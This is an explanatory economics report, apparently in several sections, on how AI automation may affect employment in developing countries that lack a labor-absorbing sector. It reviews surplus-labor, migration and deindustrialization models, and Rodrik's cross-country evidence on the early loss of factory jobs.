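# AI Automation in Economies Without a Labor-Absorbing Sector

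## What a labor-absorbing sector is and why its absence matters

As countries grew rich, most of their workers left farming. Economists call the movement of workers between farming, industry and services structural change. *Industrial Development* (Amodio, Poschke and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, traces it across two centuries. By the middle of the nineteenth century, fewer than 30 percent of British workers were in farming. In 1960 the share was still around 60 percent in South Korea and Brazil, and around 70 percent in India. In the countries that caught up fastest, above all in East Asia, many of the people who left farming went to work in factories.

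A labor-absorbing sector is a part of the economy that can hire large numbers of workers with little schooling while output per worker keeps rising. East Asia's factories did this. Much of Latin America, South Asia and Africa now has no equivalent, so people there who lose jobs to machines, cheaper imports or software tend to end up in casual work or self-employment. Whether artificial intelligence would push people into the same kinds of work depends on how it compares with those earlier shocks.

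### Why factories could hire so many

The economist Dani Rodrik (2022), in *Prospects for global economic convergence under new technologies*, attributes manufacturing's record to three properties. Much of the work required little education, so poor countries already had the workforce. Productivity in modern factories tended to catch up with rich countries' levels regardless of local policies or institutions, which left room for wages to rise. Factories could also export. A shoe plant in a poor country can therefore keep hiring after the home market has bought all the shoes it can afford.

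Services often lack one of these properties. Petty trade and similar work already take in most of the urban workforce in poor countries, but these businesses sell only to local customers. When more people open market stalls, the same spending spreads over more sellers and each one earns less. Rodrik argues that recent growth spurts in Africa, Latin America and India depended on people leaving farms for city services. He calls this kind of structural change "self-extinguishing" because the services had no productivity growth of their own to sustain it. Software, finance and other business services are productive and export, but they need educated staff. Even in India and the Philippines, where these industries did well, few workers moved into them.

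Amodio and colleagues add that factories offered stable wage work and that their technology transfers easily between countries, so latecomers could copy what others had invented. The Center for Global Development, a research organization, notes that factory payrolls also gave governments a base for collecting social insurance contributions. Hiring had limits even in the successful cases, and Amodio and colleagues report that factory output grew faster than factory employment in many of the later industrializers.

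According to Rodrik, practically no country outside East and Southeast Asia has kept more than 20 percent of its workforce in manufacturing since 1990. In many middle-income countries, manufacturing's share of employment has started to fall at much lower incomes than it did in earlier industrializers, a pattern economists call premature deindustrialization.

### Surplus labor, informal work and underemployment

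Surplus labor means workers who could leave a sector with little or no loss of its output. Suppose a family of six lives on a plot that four people can farm. If two of them leave for a factory, the harvest barely changes, and the country gains what they make there. If the factory closes and they come home, the harvest again barely changes, but the six have to divide it into smaller shares.

The idea comes from the economist Arthur Lewis. The Center for Global Development's *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs* contrasts it with the growth theory of Robert Solow, who had in mind rich countries, where almost everyone who looks for work finds it. In Solow's theory, a machine that frees a worker is clearly useful because the worker can do other valuable work. In Lewis's, jobs are scarce, so the freed worker goes back to the farm or the street stall. Real countries fall somewhere between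 the two, and it takes surveys to find out how much surplus labor each one has.

Much of this work is informal. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN labor agency, counts people as informally employed if their jobs lack basic social or legal protection and employment benefits, excluding illegal activities (Our World in Data, *Share of workers in informal employment*, 2026). This includes street vendors, the staff of unregistered workshops, and seamstresses whom registered companies pay off the books. Even an export industry can be mostly informal. Rodrik, drawing on the Asian Development Bank, puts the informal share above 90 percent in textiles and garments in Bangladesh, the world's second-largest exporter of ready-made clothes. The ILO has revised its definitions, so older and newer figures are not fully comparable.

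About 2.1 billion of the world's 3.6 billion workers are informal, according to ILO figures reported by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet. The rate is highest in Sub-Saharan Africa, at nearly nine workers in ten, according to Global Issues' *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (2026), a news summary of the ILO's findings. The World Socialist Web Site calls informality in South and South-East Asia "similarly pervasive". In Latin America, around half of workers are informal.

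Underemployment is a different problem, though it often affects the same people. The ILO defines it as having a job but not using one's full productive capacity. Surveys usually measure it by asking part-time workers whether they want, and could take, full-time hours, according to the World Bank's *FAQ* (2026) on jobs. This method counts a day laborer who gets three days of work a week, but it misses a vendor who sits at a stall for sixty hours and sells very little, because the vendor does not want more hours. Such hidden underemployment in low-productivity work is close to what Lewis meant by surplus labor.

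Open unemployment, the share of the labor force without work and looking for it, misses nearly all of this. The ILO's standard counts a person as employed after one hour of paid work in the survey week, and few people in poor countries can afford to go without that hour. IPS's *For Development, Jobs May Outweigh Growth, World Bank Says* (2012) reports that Martin Rama, a senior World Bank economist, told journalists that public support in many countries is too limited to sustain anyone through a long spell without a job. He added that most of the poor work long hours and still do not earn enough.

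Aggregate data fit this account. World Bank economists Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026) find in *The Global Jobs Challenge* that an extra percentage point of output growth is associated with only 0.2 points of employment growth in developing economies, against 0.4 in advanced ones. They suggest this is partly because workers in poorer countries move between formal and informal work as economic conditions change, while workers in rich countries move in and out of unemployment. Earnings and hours adjust too. An AI shock would therefore probably affect pay, hours and the informal share of employment well before the unemployment rate, so a study of unemployment alone could miss it.

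### How large the jobs gap is

The workforce in these regions is also growing fast. About 1.2 billion people in developing economies will reach working age between 2025 and 2035, including just over 330 million in sub-Saharan Africa, 280 million in South Asia and 100 million in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Center for Global Development expects only about 420 million jobs for them, leaving a gap of roughly 800 million before AI replaces any workers.

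Those numbers go back at least to August 2024, when the World Bank (2024) forecast 420 million new jobs over ten years and acknowledged that some of the remaining young people would be in further education. Its *Leadership Perspectives* page gives the unrounded figure, 424 million. By February 2026 its president, Ajay Banga, was citing about 400 million jobs over ten to fifteen years.

The full report by Chrimes and colleagues appears to use the same number, about 400 million, but only for how many of the 1.2 billion young people would hold a job in 2035. The report labels this extrapolation illustrative. About 300 million more would be out of work, school and training. The Center for Global Development points out that the other 500 million or so would still be in education or training, many of them having only just reached working age. The "gap" of 800 million therefore consists mostly of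 students. The 300 million is a better guide to how many young people would be left out, and it compares with about 240 million in 2025.

There is another difficulty. The 1.2 billion counts everyone who comes of age and subtracts nobody who retires. Chrimes and colleagues give two alternatives that do subtract them, and the estimates shrink a good deal:

| Measure, 2025 to 2035 | Developing economies | Sub-Saharan Africa |
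|---|---|---|
| Young people reaching working age | 1.2 billion | 332 million |
| Net growth of the working-age population | 447 million | 234 million |
| Extra jobs needed to hold employment ratios at their 2010–19 average | 269 million | 168 million |

If developing countries were on course to add a net 420 million jobs, they would have more than enough to keep their employment ratios constant. The number of young people reaching working age can differ greatly from the change in the working-age population. In East Asia, 280 million young people will reach working age while the working-age population as a whole falls by 25 million. The number of jobs needed also depends on assumptions about who will look for work. For India alone, varying these assumptions changes the number needed by 2030 from 60 million to 148 million.

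Sub-Saharan Africa faces the largest shortfall on every measure, and would need 168 million more jobs in a decade by even the most modest one. All of these measures also count work at a market stall the same as a factory job, so a country could create every job in the bottom row of the table and still have no labor-absorbing sector.

### What AI does to a job

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or computer code on request, after training on very large collections of examples. An AI agent uses this software to do a task in several steps. It might look up a customer's order, issue a refund and write a reply, with little or no human checking.

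Displacement is the loss of work when a machine or program takes over tasks that people did. Augmentation means that a technology raises what a worker can produce without taking over the job. The distinction is less clear for a workforce than for a single worker. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-service agents, most of them outside the United States. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, an AI assistant raised the rate at which the agents resolved problems by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among the least experienced and least skilled. The assistant augmented each agent's work, but if customers bring no more problems than before, the company can handle them with about 12 percent fewer hours of labor, and some agents may lose their jobs.

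Automation usually takes over some of a job's tasks before it takes over the whole job. The remaining tasks then have to be combined into new jobs, and workers have to be able to move into those jobs. The Center for Global Development argues that this is harder where a protected minority holds formal jobs and everyone else works informally. The protected minority then gets most of the gains, while other workers bear most of the losses.

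### Six questions for comparing AI with earlier episodes

Tractors, cheap imports and industrial robots have all displaced workers, with quite different results across countries. Six questions help explain why, and each can also be asked about AI.

1. Who loses work? Labor-saving technology in manufacturing fell hardest on people with little schooling, the workers whom poor countries have in abundance. In Rodrik's data for forty mostly richer economies, low-skilled jobs account for almost all of the decline in factories' use of labor. Generative AI reaches into offices and call centers, whose staff have more education and often hold the formal jobs that are in short supply. There are fewer of them. A displaced clerk may still take work that would have gone to someone with less schooling, though, so the loss can move down the ladder.

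2. Does the shock come from adoption at home or from world markets? A landowner who buys a harvester displaces workers nearby, and a government can at least see it happen. World prices work at a distance. In Rodrik's model, producers in rich countries use a machine-heavy method, an invention makes it cheaper, and the world price of the product falls. A factory in a poor country that relied on cheap labor now has costs above that price. It must switch to the machines and employ fewer people, or give up the market. An AI agent could do the same to a call center in Manila whose client is in Ohio. The Center for Global Development suggests that developing countries may have some shelter, because they adopt technology more slowly and automation costs more there relative to wages. That shelter does nothing for a firm whose foreign customers automate.

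3. How fast is it? A sector that loses 2 percent of its jobs a year can shrink without dismissing anyone, because roughly that many workers retire. At 10 percent a year it has to dismiss people in mid-career. In a young country even the slow version hurts, since the jobs that disappear are the ones new entrants would have taken. In sub-Saharan Africa, the entrants of the decade to 2035 will equal more than 40 percent of the region's 2025 working-age population.

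4. Is another sector hiring? South Koreans who left farming in the 1970s and 1980s could go to factories that wanted them. Where no such employer exists, the same displacement swells the informal sector and lowers what people already in it can earn. Rodrik expects farming to go on releasing workers as it grows more productive, which leaves services, most of them small, local and unproductive.

5. Does demand grow as the product gets cheaper? If a machine halves the labor in each unit, sales must double to keep the same number of people at work. An exporter with a small share of a large market might manage that. Food producers selling at home usually cannot, since households that grow richer raise their spending on food by less than their income. In the United States the number of bank tellers kept rising for two decades after cash machines arrived, as the Center for Global Development notes,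 so the outcome is hard to guess from the technology alone.

6. Who receives the gains? The savings from a new technology reach buyers as lower prices, the remaining workers as higher pay, or owners as profit. If the people who receive them spend or invest the money nearby, other jobs follow: a farmer who does well out of a harvester may build a house and hire masons. A subscription to a foreign AI service sends part of the money abroad. But a shopkeeper who gets bookkeeping done for almost nothing keeps a gain too, and spends it in the same town.

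## Economic models of where displaced workers go

A clerk or machinist who loses a formal job in a poor country can look for another one, get by on informal work in the city, or go back to a family farm. Economists have modeled that choice since the 1950s, and a few recent models include AI. The models' predictions differ sharply, mostly because of different assumptions about who can move and what informal work pays.

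### Surplus labor in the Lewis model

Lewis (1954) divided a poor economy into two sectors. In the capitalist sector, owners hire workers for wages and invest part of their profits. In the subsistence sector, people farm, trade and do odd jobs with very little equipment, and many of them are surplus labor. Besides farm workers, Lewis listed dockworkers, jobbing gardeners and the young men who rush up to carry a traveler's bag, and thought that these trades could often do the same work with half the people. He saw the same surplus among petty traders, whose markets were so crowded that each made only a few sales.

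An employer who can draw on surplus labor need not raise wages as the factory becomes more productive, because a wage somewhat above subsistence earnings attracts as many workers as the employer wants. The United Nations (2008), in an article on Lewis, describes this wage as depending on labor's opportunity cost, meaning what workers give up by taking the job. The gains from higher productivity therefore go into profits, which owners reinvest to hire more people until the surplus runs out and wages start to rise.

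Displacement reverses the movement of workers into factories, returning a dismissed worker to the subsistence sector to share its output. Wages in the remaining factory jobs do not change. Whether the worker ever gets another factory job depends on whether the owner invests the savings in a second workshop or in more labor-saving machines.

### The Harris–Todaro model with informal work

In Lewis's model, people have no reason to move to a city that has no jobs for them. Harris and Todaro, in *Migration, Unemployment and Development* (1970), observed that people in tropical Africa were leaving farms for cities at a growing rate, even though farm work still added to output and many city residents were unemployed. They argued that migrants weigh a chance of a high wage against the certainty of a low one. *Life Earnings and Rural‐Urban Migration* compares the move to a lottery ticket. Khan (2007),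 in *The Harris-Todaro Hypothesis*, defines the model's equilibrium as the point where expected wages are equal in city and countryside, whereas older theory required wages themselves to be equal. An expected wage is the average of the possible incomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

In the original model, city workers who don't get a formal job are unemployed. In later versions they do informal work. Suppose that formal city jobs pay 100 a month, farm work pays 50 and informal city work pays 20, and that 300,000 people hold formal jobs. If everyone in the city has the same chance *p* of a formal job, the expected city wage is 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*). People stop moving to the city when this equals 50, which makes *p* 0.375. The city workforce is then 300,000 divided by 0.375, or 800,000. The other 500,000 workers do informal work for less than half of what they could make on a farm.

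If 30,000 formal jobs disappear and none of the three pay levels changes, people leave the city until the chance of a formal job is back at 0.375. The workforce falls by 80,000 to 720,000 (270,000 divided by 0.375), and informal work shrinks by 50,000. This happens because each formal job had kept about 2.7 people in the city, the one who held it and 1.7 others who hoped to get one. By the same arithmetic, creating 30,000 formal jobs would add 50,000 informal workers.

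If nobody can leave, the 30,000 join the informal sector, bringing it to 530,000 workers who share the same customers. Before the layoffs, those customers spent 10 million a month on informal goods and services (500,000 workers times 20). If that spending holds, average informal pay falls from 20 to 18.9. It probably falls further, because formal workers are among the customers. If spending drops by a tenth, in line with the formal payroll, average informal pay falls to 17.

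| | Formal workers | Informal workers | Average informal pay | Average city pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 300,000 | 500,000 | 20 | 50 |
| After, people free to leave | 270,000 | 450,000 | 20 | 50 |
| After, nobody leaves, spending fixed | 270,000 | 530,000 | 18.9 | 46.3 |
| After, nobody leaves, spending falls by a tenth | 270,000 | 530,000 | 17.0 | 45.0 |

Which case applies depends first on how farm pay responds when people return to the countryside. The exodus of 80,000 requires farm pay to stay at 50 however many people return, and Lewis gave a reason to doubt that. Suppose 750,000 people farm the land around the city and the size of the harvest is fixed. Once about 30,000 have returned, farm pay has fallen 4 percent, to 48, and the city is no longer worth leaving. Informal work then stays at about 500,000 instead of declining. Returnees push farm pay down faster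 where fewer people farm. *Rural-Urban Migration at High Urbanization Levels* (2020) points out that many developing countries were largely rural when Harris and Todaro wrote and are now highly urbanized. The second case looks more likely in those countries.

The effect also depends on who was eligible for the lost jobs. The model assumes that every city worker has the same chance of getting them. But if a bank closes a back office that hired only people with a secondary education, the city is no less attractive to a migrant with four years of schooling, who could not have worked there. The dismissed clerk may have grown up in the city and have no land to return to. AI that replaces office staff would therefore probably send fewer people out of the city than the model implies.

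Some of the adjustment can happen without anyone going home. If 40,000 people normally arrive each year, two years without newcomers also leave the workforce 80,000 smaller than it would have been. Informal workers earn less while this happens. Only data on regions that lost jobs can show how many people move.

### Losing factory jobs through world prices

In the Harris–Todaro model the formal jobs simply vanish. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, shows how a country can lose them because of changes abroad. A country's workforce is split between manufacturing, with a share *α* of the workers, and everything else. Output in the two sectors is

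$$q_m = \theta_m\,\alpha^{\beta_m}, \qquad q_n = \theta_n\,(1-\alpha)^{\beta_n}$$

Here *θ* stands for a sector's productivity, and each *β* lies between 0 and 1, so every extra worker adds a little less than the one before. Workers move between the sectors until the last one hired earns the same in both. If *p* is the price of manufactures relative to other goods, that means

$$p\,\theta_m\,\beta_m\,\alpha^{\beta_m-1} = \theta_n\,\beta_n\,(1-\alpha)^{\beta_n-1}$$

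A small country that trades freely has to take *p* from the world market. Writing proportional changes with a hat and solving for the change in manufacturing's share of jobs gives

$$d\alpha = \frac{\hat{p} + \hat{\theta}_m - \hat{\theta}_n}{\frac{1-\beta_m}{\alpha} + \frac{1-\beta_n}{1-\alpha}}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines whether factory jobs grow or shrink. If domestic productivity does not change, the share falls whenever the world price falls.

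When an invention makes factories in rich countries more productive, the price of manufactured goods falls. Rodrik assumes that buyers there respond weakly, with an elasticity of substitution between manufactures and other goods (how readily people switch when relative prices change) below one. In a rich economy that trades little, the invention therefore reduces factory employment.

If, for illustration, 15 percent of the workforce is in factories and both values of *β* are 0.6, a 10 percent fall in the world price of manufactures lowers the factory share of the workforce to about 12 percent. To keep it at 15 percent, the country's factories would have to become 11 percent more productive while productivity in the other sector stayed the same.

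In a small open economy, productivity growth in domestic factories protects factory jobs because foreigners buy the extra output. This suggests that a call center in Manila may lose more jobs by not adopting AI software than by adopting it. But in Rodrik's model, productivity growth raises every worker's output, whereas software that answers calls by itself replaces the worker. The argument also depends on the world market absorbing the country's extra output without a further fall in price. That is reasonable for one small exporter, but less so if every exporter adopts the same tool in the same year.

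Rodrik also assumes full employment. People who leave the factories start work in the other sector at once, at the same wage as everyone else. In the example, that wage falls by only about 1.4 percent, measured in the other sector's output, and cheaper manufactures would more than offset the loss for a household that spends over 14 percent of its budget on them. The model explains why factory jobs disappear, but it leaves out the source of the hardship, which is that the other sector may consist largely of market stalls.

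*A Technology-Gap Model of 'Premature' Deindustrialization* offers a rival explanation that needs no foreign price shock. In the model, frontier productivity grows fastest in farming and slowest in services, and countries differ in how late they adopt each sector's technology. Those lags alone can make latecomers' manufacturing peak at a lower share and a lower income. We cannot tell from theory which mechanism mattered more, but Rodrik's regressions suggest it was trade, since exporters of manufactures escaped most of the decline.

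### Cheaper AI in an economy with informal work

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, put foreign prices and informal work into one model, which they fit to a typical Latin American economy. Formal firms make tradable goods using capital *K*, formal workers *L* and AI services *M* that they buy from abroad. Production has two layers:

$$Z = \left[\theta M^{\rho} + (1-\theta)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad Y = A\,K^{0.4}\,Z^{0.6}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

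The inner layer combines AI with formal labor into a bundle *Z*, and the outer layer combines *Z* with capital. Capital's share of formal output stays at 40 percent whatever happens to AI. The effect of cheaper AI on workers' share of a firm's spending depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal labor. When *σ* is above one, cheaper AI shifts spending from workers to AI. When it is below one, firms need the two together, so cheaper AI raises workers' share.

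The informal sector uses only labor, and its returns diminish as more people enter. It sells only in the domestic market. One household supplies all the labor and moves its hours freely between the two sectors until an hour pays the same in both.

Montes-Rojas and colleagues calibrate their model so that half of all work is informal, the Latin American average in their survey data. They set *θ*, the weight on AI, at 0.1. Nobody has estimated *σ* for AI in Latin America, so they run the model twice, with *σ* at 1.5 (substitution) and at 0.8 (complementarity). In each run, the world price of AI falls by 1 percent and then recovers, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each quarter. The table sums the deviations from normal over 20 quarters, in thousandths, so all the effects are tiny.

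| Sum over 20 quarters, in thousandths | Substitution (*σ* = 1.5) | Complementarity (*σ* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |
| External debt | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Montes-Rojas and colleagues describe the informal sector as a buffer that takes in displaced workers, but their results only partly support this. Under substitution, informal employment grows about five times as much as formal employment shrinks, so most of the growth must come from people working more hours at a higher wage. Informal employment grows even more under complementarity, where AI creates formal jobs. If the two sectors start out equal in size, the informal share of all work rises slightly in both runs.

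Surprisingly, the wage also rises when AI substitutes for workers. Formal firms sell at a world price, so cheaper AI leads them to expand as well as to replace people. At an unchanged wage, the production function implies that expansion outweighs replacement for any *σ* below 2.5, which is one divided by capital's share. Formal employment still falls at 1.5 because the wage rises. The household is richer and buys more informal goods, which raises their price and draws workers away from formal firms. Workers in this model therefore move from formal to informal work at higher pay, unlike a dismissed bank clerk who starts selling phone cards.

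This explains why the threshold between gaining and losing formal jobs is not at *σ* = 1. Montes-Rojas and colleagues find it near 1.35 in the main version of their model, and about 1.88 if households switch easily between formal and informal goods. If households buy the two in nearly fixed proportions, formal employment falls at first even when AI and workers are complements, because extra formal output requires extra informal output and the workers to make it.

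In a different experiment, formal firms shift toward AI although its price has not changed. Formal employment falls, and so do informal employment and wages, because workers with less income buy less from informal sellers. Total hours worked fall. The model's household can work less because it chooses its hours and has capital income to live on, unlike most street vendors. In a real city, more people would probably be selling to fewer customers, as in the third and fourth rows of the Harris–Todaro table.

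Three assumptions keep the modeled losses small. First, people can change sectors freely and get a formal job whenever they want one, whereas in Harris and Todaro's model formal jobs are scarce and people wait for them. Second, an hour pays the same in both sectors, so a worker who falls into informal work loses nothing, whereas in the worked example the worker loses 80 out of 100. Third, there is a single household, so the dismissed worker shares the wages of those who kept their jobs and the profits of the firm that cut them. Such a model can show how many hours move between sectors, but it will miss most of the harm.

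Montes-Rojas and colleagues say that their welfare results cannot show who gains and who loses, and they propose separating formal households from informal ones that live hand to mouth. For the one household in their model, they report a welfare gain of 0.04 percent under substitution and 0.52 percent under complementarity. These figures deserve little weight because, in the complementarity case, informal labor income makes a negative contribution of 0.38 percent even though the wage and informal employment both rise.

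The other limit is that Montes-Rojas and colleagues solve the model with an approximation that works for small, temporary changes around a steady state. A large and lasting fall in the price of AI could have effects that are not proportional to the model's results.

### Premature de-professionalization

Where factories have stopped hiring, governments often hope that exported services will create good jobs instead. Liu (2024) argues in the World Bank working paper *Generative AI* that AI may close off that route too. Liu calls this "premature de-professionalization", meaning that the share of workers in high-skill services (information technology, finance, and professional and technical work) peaks earlier, at a lower level and at a lower income than it would have without AI.

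Two forces drive the result. As people get richer, they spend more on these services, which adds jobs. As the services become more productive, their prices fall, and because demand for them is inelastic, their share of total spending shrinks, which removes jobs. In Liu's equation, the sector's employment share grows by 1.1 times real income growth, minus half of the sector's productivity growth. If the sector's productivity grows by 2 percent a year, the share rises as long as real incomes grow by more than about 0.9 percent a year. Liu's AI scenario raises productivity growth to 3 percent, which raises that threshold to about 1.4 percent. Because income growth slows over time in the model, the share starts to fall sooner in the AI scenario.

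In the simulation without AI, high-skill services rise from 1 percent of employment to a peak of 8 percent after 60 years. With AI, the peak is lower and earlier, and real income after a century is only 2.4 percent higher than without it. If AI speeds up productivity in every sector, income ends up 19 percent higher.

These results all depend on the elasticity of substitution, which Liu sets at 0.5 using estimates for broad sectors. If it were above one, higher productivity would add jobs. Companies might well buy far more software or legal work once it becomes cheap, and Liu acknowledges that the model may understate demand because it leaves out services sold to businesses.

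For a small open economy, Liu makes a different argument, close to Rodrik's. If AI lowers the world price of accounting and local accountants do not become more productive, accounting firms can no longer pay the wage workers earn elsewhere, and the country stops producing accounting services. If the same happens in manufacturing, only farming and local services are left. The exit is complete because the model has constant returns and no trade costs. Under Rodrik's assumption of diminishing returns, the sector would shrink but survive.

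In Liu's model, an accountant who becomes a farmhand loses nothing, because labor is the only input and earns the same everywhere. A country that exports crops even gains when the services it imports become cheaper. The fall in living standards that Liu warns of comes from two conditions outside this mechanism. Workers earn and learn more in good jobs than in bad ones, and a country whose farm productivity grows slowly may struggle to pay for imports. Both are plausible, but the simulations do not test the first.

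Few workers are at risk today, since high-skill services account for no more than 3 percent of jobs even in India and the Philippines, according to Liu. That share may exclude call centers, because Liu groups administrative support, which usually includes call center work, with low-skill services that are not traded internationally. If so, the model counts one of the export jobs most open to automation as part of the sector that absorbs displaced workers.

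### Cheap labor and the terms of trade

Liu's crop exporter gains because it buys what AI makes cheaper. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, look at countries that sell it. Such a country has workers and no capital. It makes labor-intensive goods, such as garments, and trades them for consumer goods, which the rich countries make by combining labor-intensive goods with capital. World output is

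$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where *L* counts workers in all countries, *α* is now capital's share of income, and labor gets the rest. The wage is also the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. Automation raises *α*. It makes the world richer, but it gives labor a smaller share.

Suppose there are three units of capital per worker and *α* rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker rises 12 percent and the wage falls 7 percent. The labor-exporting country becomes 7 percent poorer while the world as a whole becomes richer. Within one country, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that no institution can do this across borders on the scale required.

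Automation makes a country worse off in this model only if two conditions hold. First, capital must be abundant enough for firms to want the new method, but not so abundant that the extra output raises wages anyway. When *α* is 0.4, this range is 1 to about 5.3 units of capital per worker, in the model's units. Second, the country must own little capital itself. Starting from the numbers above, a small step of automation makes a country worse off only if it has less than about a quarter of the world's average capital per worker. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz think some emerging economies, such as China, may gain while poorer ones lose.

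Korinek and Stiglitz call this fall in wages a short-run result. Automation raises the return on capital, so people save and invest more. If the return eventually goes back to its old level, and labor is the only input that cannot accumulate, workers end up better off. If a third input is in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, its owners can take all the gains, and wages can stay lower permanently. Korinek and Stiglitz also allow that some technology raises the demand for labor, such as tools that direct a worker's attention to where it is most useful.

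The model has no informal sector and no unemployment, so the entire loss shows up as lower wages for everyone. It also assumes that trade equalizes unskilled wages worldwide. This assumption matters most for the model's optimistic long-run outcome, in which a new factory in Texas raises the wage of a seamstress in Dhaka. If transport costs, tariffs or a lack of buyers cut her off from the world market, the new capital does not raise her wage.

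## Cross-country data on the early loss of factory jobs

Rodrik designed the model of falling world prices to explain why countries that industrialized late were losing factory jobs at much lower incomes than Western Europe had. The version of *Premature Deindustrialization* published in 2016 tracks manufacturing's share of jobs and output in 42 countries, rich and poor, from around 1950 to the early 2010s. Rodrik mostly values output at constant 2005 prices because factory goods have become cheaper relative to other things, so a country can make more of them every year and still see their share of spending fall.

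Manufacturing's share usually rises and then falls as a country gets richer. To find out whether this hump had shifted over time, Rodrik estimated

$$m_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N_{it} + \beta_2 (\ln N_{it})^2 + \beta_3 \ln y_{it} + \beta_4 (\ln y_{it})^2 + D_i + P_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *m* is manufacturing's share in country *i* and year *t*, *N* is population, *y* is income per person and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The squared income term lets the share rise and then fall as income grows. *D* is a constant for each country, which removes permanent differences such as geography. *P* is a constant for each period that measures how far the share was above or below its pre-1960 level in a country of the same size and income.

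The period effects for jobs become steadily more negative, from −2.9 percentage points in the 1960s to −4.4 in the 1970s, −6.6 in the 1980s, −8.6 in the 1990s and −11.7 from 2000 on. This means that from 2000 on, about 12 fewer of every 100 workers were in factories than in the 1950s at the same income and population. The fall in output was much smaller, at 3.5 points. A separate dataset, which starts in 1970 and covers up to 87 countries, shows a similar decline in jobs.

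### The peak before and after 1990

The period effects show that the hump got lower, but it could also have moved toward lower incomes. To test this, Rodrik let the income terms differ before and after 1990 and calculated the income at which each curve peaks. Incomes are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
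| Peak share of jobs | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per person at that peak | $11,048 | $4,273 |
| Peak share of output | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per person at that peak | $47,099 | $20,537 |

Manufacturing's peak share of jobs fell by only 2.6 percentage points after 1990, but countries now reach that peak at about 40 percent of the earlier income, a statistically clear difference. The result for output is weaker because the margins of error for the two periods overlap and the estimated pre-1990 peak is at an income of $47,099, which no country in the sample was near at the time. Rodrik concedes that 1990 is a somewhat arbitrary dividing line.

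A World Bank blog post republished by the World Economic Forum (2015) gives an even steeper drop in the income at which deindustrialization starts, from $34,000 in 1970 to around $9,000 in 2010. Because the two sets of dollar figures differ widely, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than any particular threshold.

### Latin America, Africa and Asia

The average combines regions that differ widely. The table gives Rodrik's period effects for the years from 2000 on, relative to the years before 1960, except in Africa, where the data start in the 1960s.

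| Change in manufacturing's share, in percentage points | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rich countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Nine Latin American countries | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Eleven Asian countries | +0.4 (not significant) | +4.4 |
| Ten sub-Saharan countries, without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

Relative to what its income would predict, Latin America lost more factory jobs than the rich countries did, and it also lost manufacturing output, while Asia lost neither. The African result depends on leaving out Mauritius, a successful exporter of manufactures with little more than a million people. Every country counts equally in the regression, so including Mauritius makes the African effects on both jobs and output indistinguishable from zero.

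### Separating trade from technology

Rodrik separates the effects of trade and technology on factory jobs by comparing jobs with output. If lower prices do little to increase demand, better machines cut jobs, but manufacturing's share of output holds steady or rises. If foreign competitors take the customers, jobs and output both fall. The comparison points to technology in rich countries, which lost jobs but kept their output, and to trade in Latin America, which lost both.

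Rodrik divided the countries by whether manufactures made up more than 75 percent of their exports. Countries below that line lost 12.0 points of employment share and 12.3 points of output share. Countries above it lost 8.9 points of employment share, and their output share did not fall. In the larger dataset, the two groups' job losses were almost the same, at 6.6 and 6.9 points, and only output differed. Strength in manufactured exports thus protected a country's factory output far better than its factory jobs.

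The timing in Latin America also complicates the trade explanation. Most countries there opened to imports in the second half of the 1980s and the early 1990s. The output effect fits that timing reasonably well, going from −1.7 points in the 1970s to −7.8 in the 1990s. But the jobs effect had already reached −5.0 points in the 1970s, more than a third of its eventual size. Some of the early job loss looks more like the result of labor-saving technology than of imports.

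Rodrik (2017), in *Premature Deindustrialisation in the Developing World*, reports that countries with smaller manufacturing sectors moved further away from manufacturing, as one would expect if falling world prices were hurting the weakest producers.

None of this establishes causes. The regression does not include imports or machines, so a period effect combines their influence with everything else that happened in those years, including Latin America's debt crisis of the 1980s, swings in exchange rates and commodity booms. The split between exporters and other countries is partly a result of the job losses it is supposed to explain, since a country whose factories have closed will not have manufactures as three quarters of its exports. If losing factories makes a country poorer, comparing it with others at the same income also hides part of the damage. China's growth affected every other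 country, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

### Whether manufacturing shrank or moved

Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets (2017) argue that manufacturing has not shrunk worldwide but has moved to a small number of populous countries. Rodrik's own output figures are consistent with that. Manufacturing made up 17 percent of world output in 1970 and 18 percent in 2013. China's share of world manufacturing rose from 2 percent in 1990 to 18 percent in 2013, while the combined share of the United States and Western Europe fell from 40 to 32 percent. Latin America's share was 6 percent in both years, even though manufacturing fell from 19 to 16 percent of the region's own output, so it is too simple to say that Chinese factories replaced Latin American ones.

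Rodrik (2026), in a set of slides titled *Towards a New Growth Model*, doubts that poorer countries will gain factory jobs as Chinese wages rise. China has lost 31 million manufacturing jobs since 2011, but Rodrik warns that this does not mean the jobs will go elsewhere. The evidence that manufacturing has only moved, and so could move again, is mostly about output, and world output can hold up while the number of workers needed to produce it falls.

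### The dispute over Africa's factory jobs

Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021) built a database for *A manufacturing renaissance?* that covers 51 countries, 18 of them in sub-Saharan Africa, from 1990 to 2018. It shows factory jobs declining in much of the developing world until the early 2000s and then recovering in many countries. Manufacturing's average share of employment in developing Asia rose from 11.9 percent in 2010 to 13.4 percent in 2018. In sub-Saharan Africa it rose from 7.2 to 8.4 percent, while in Latin America it kept falling, to 10.3 percent. At its height in the 1960s and 1970s, manufacturing employed a quarter to a third of workers in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

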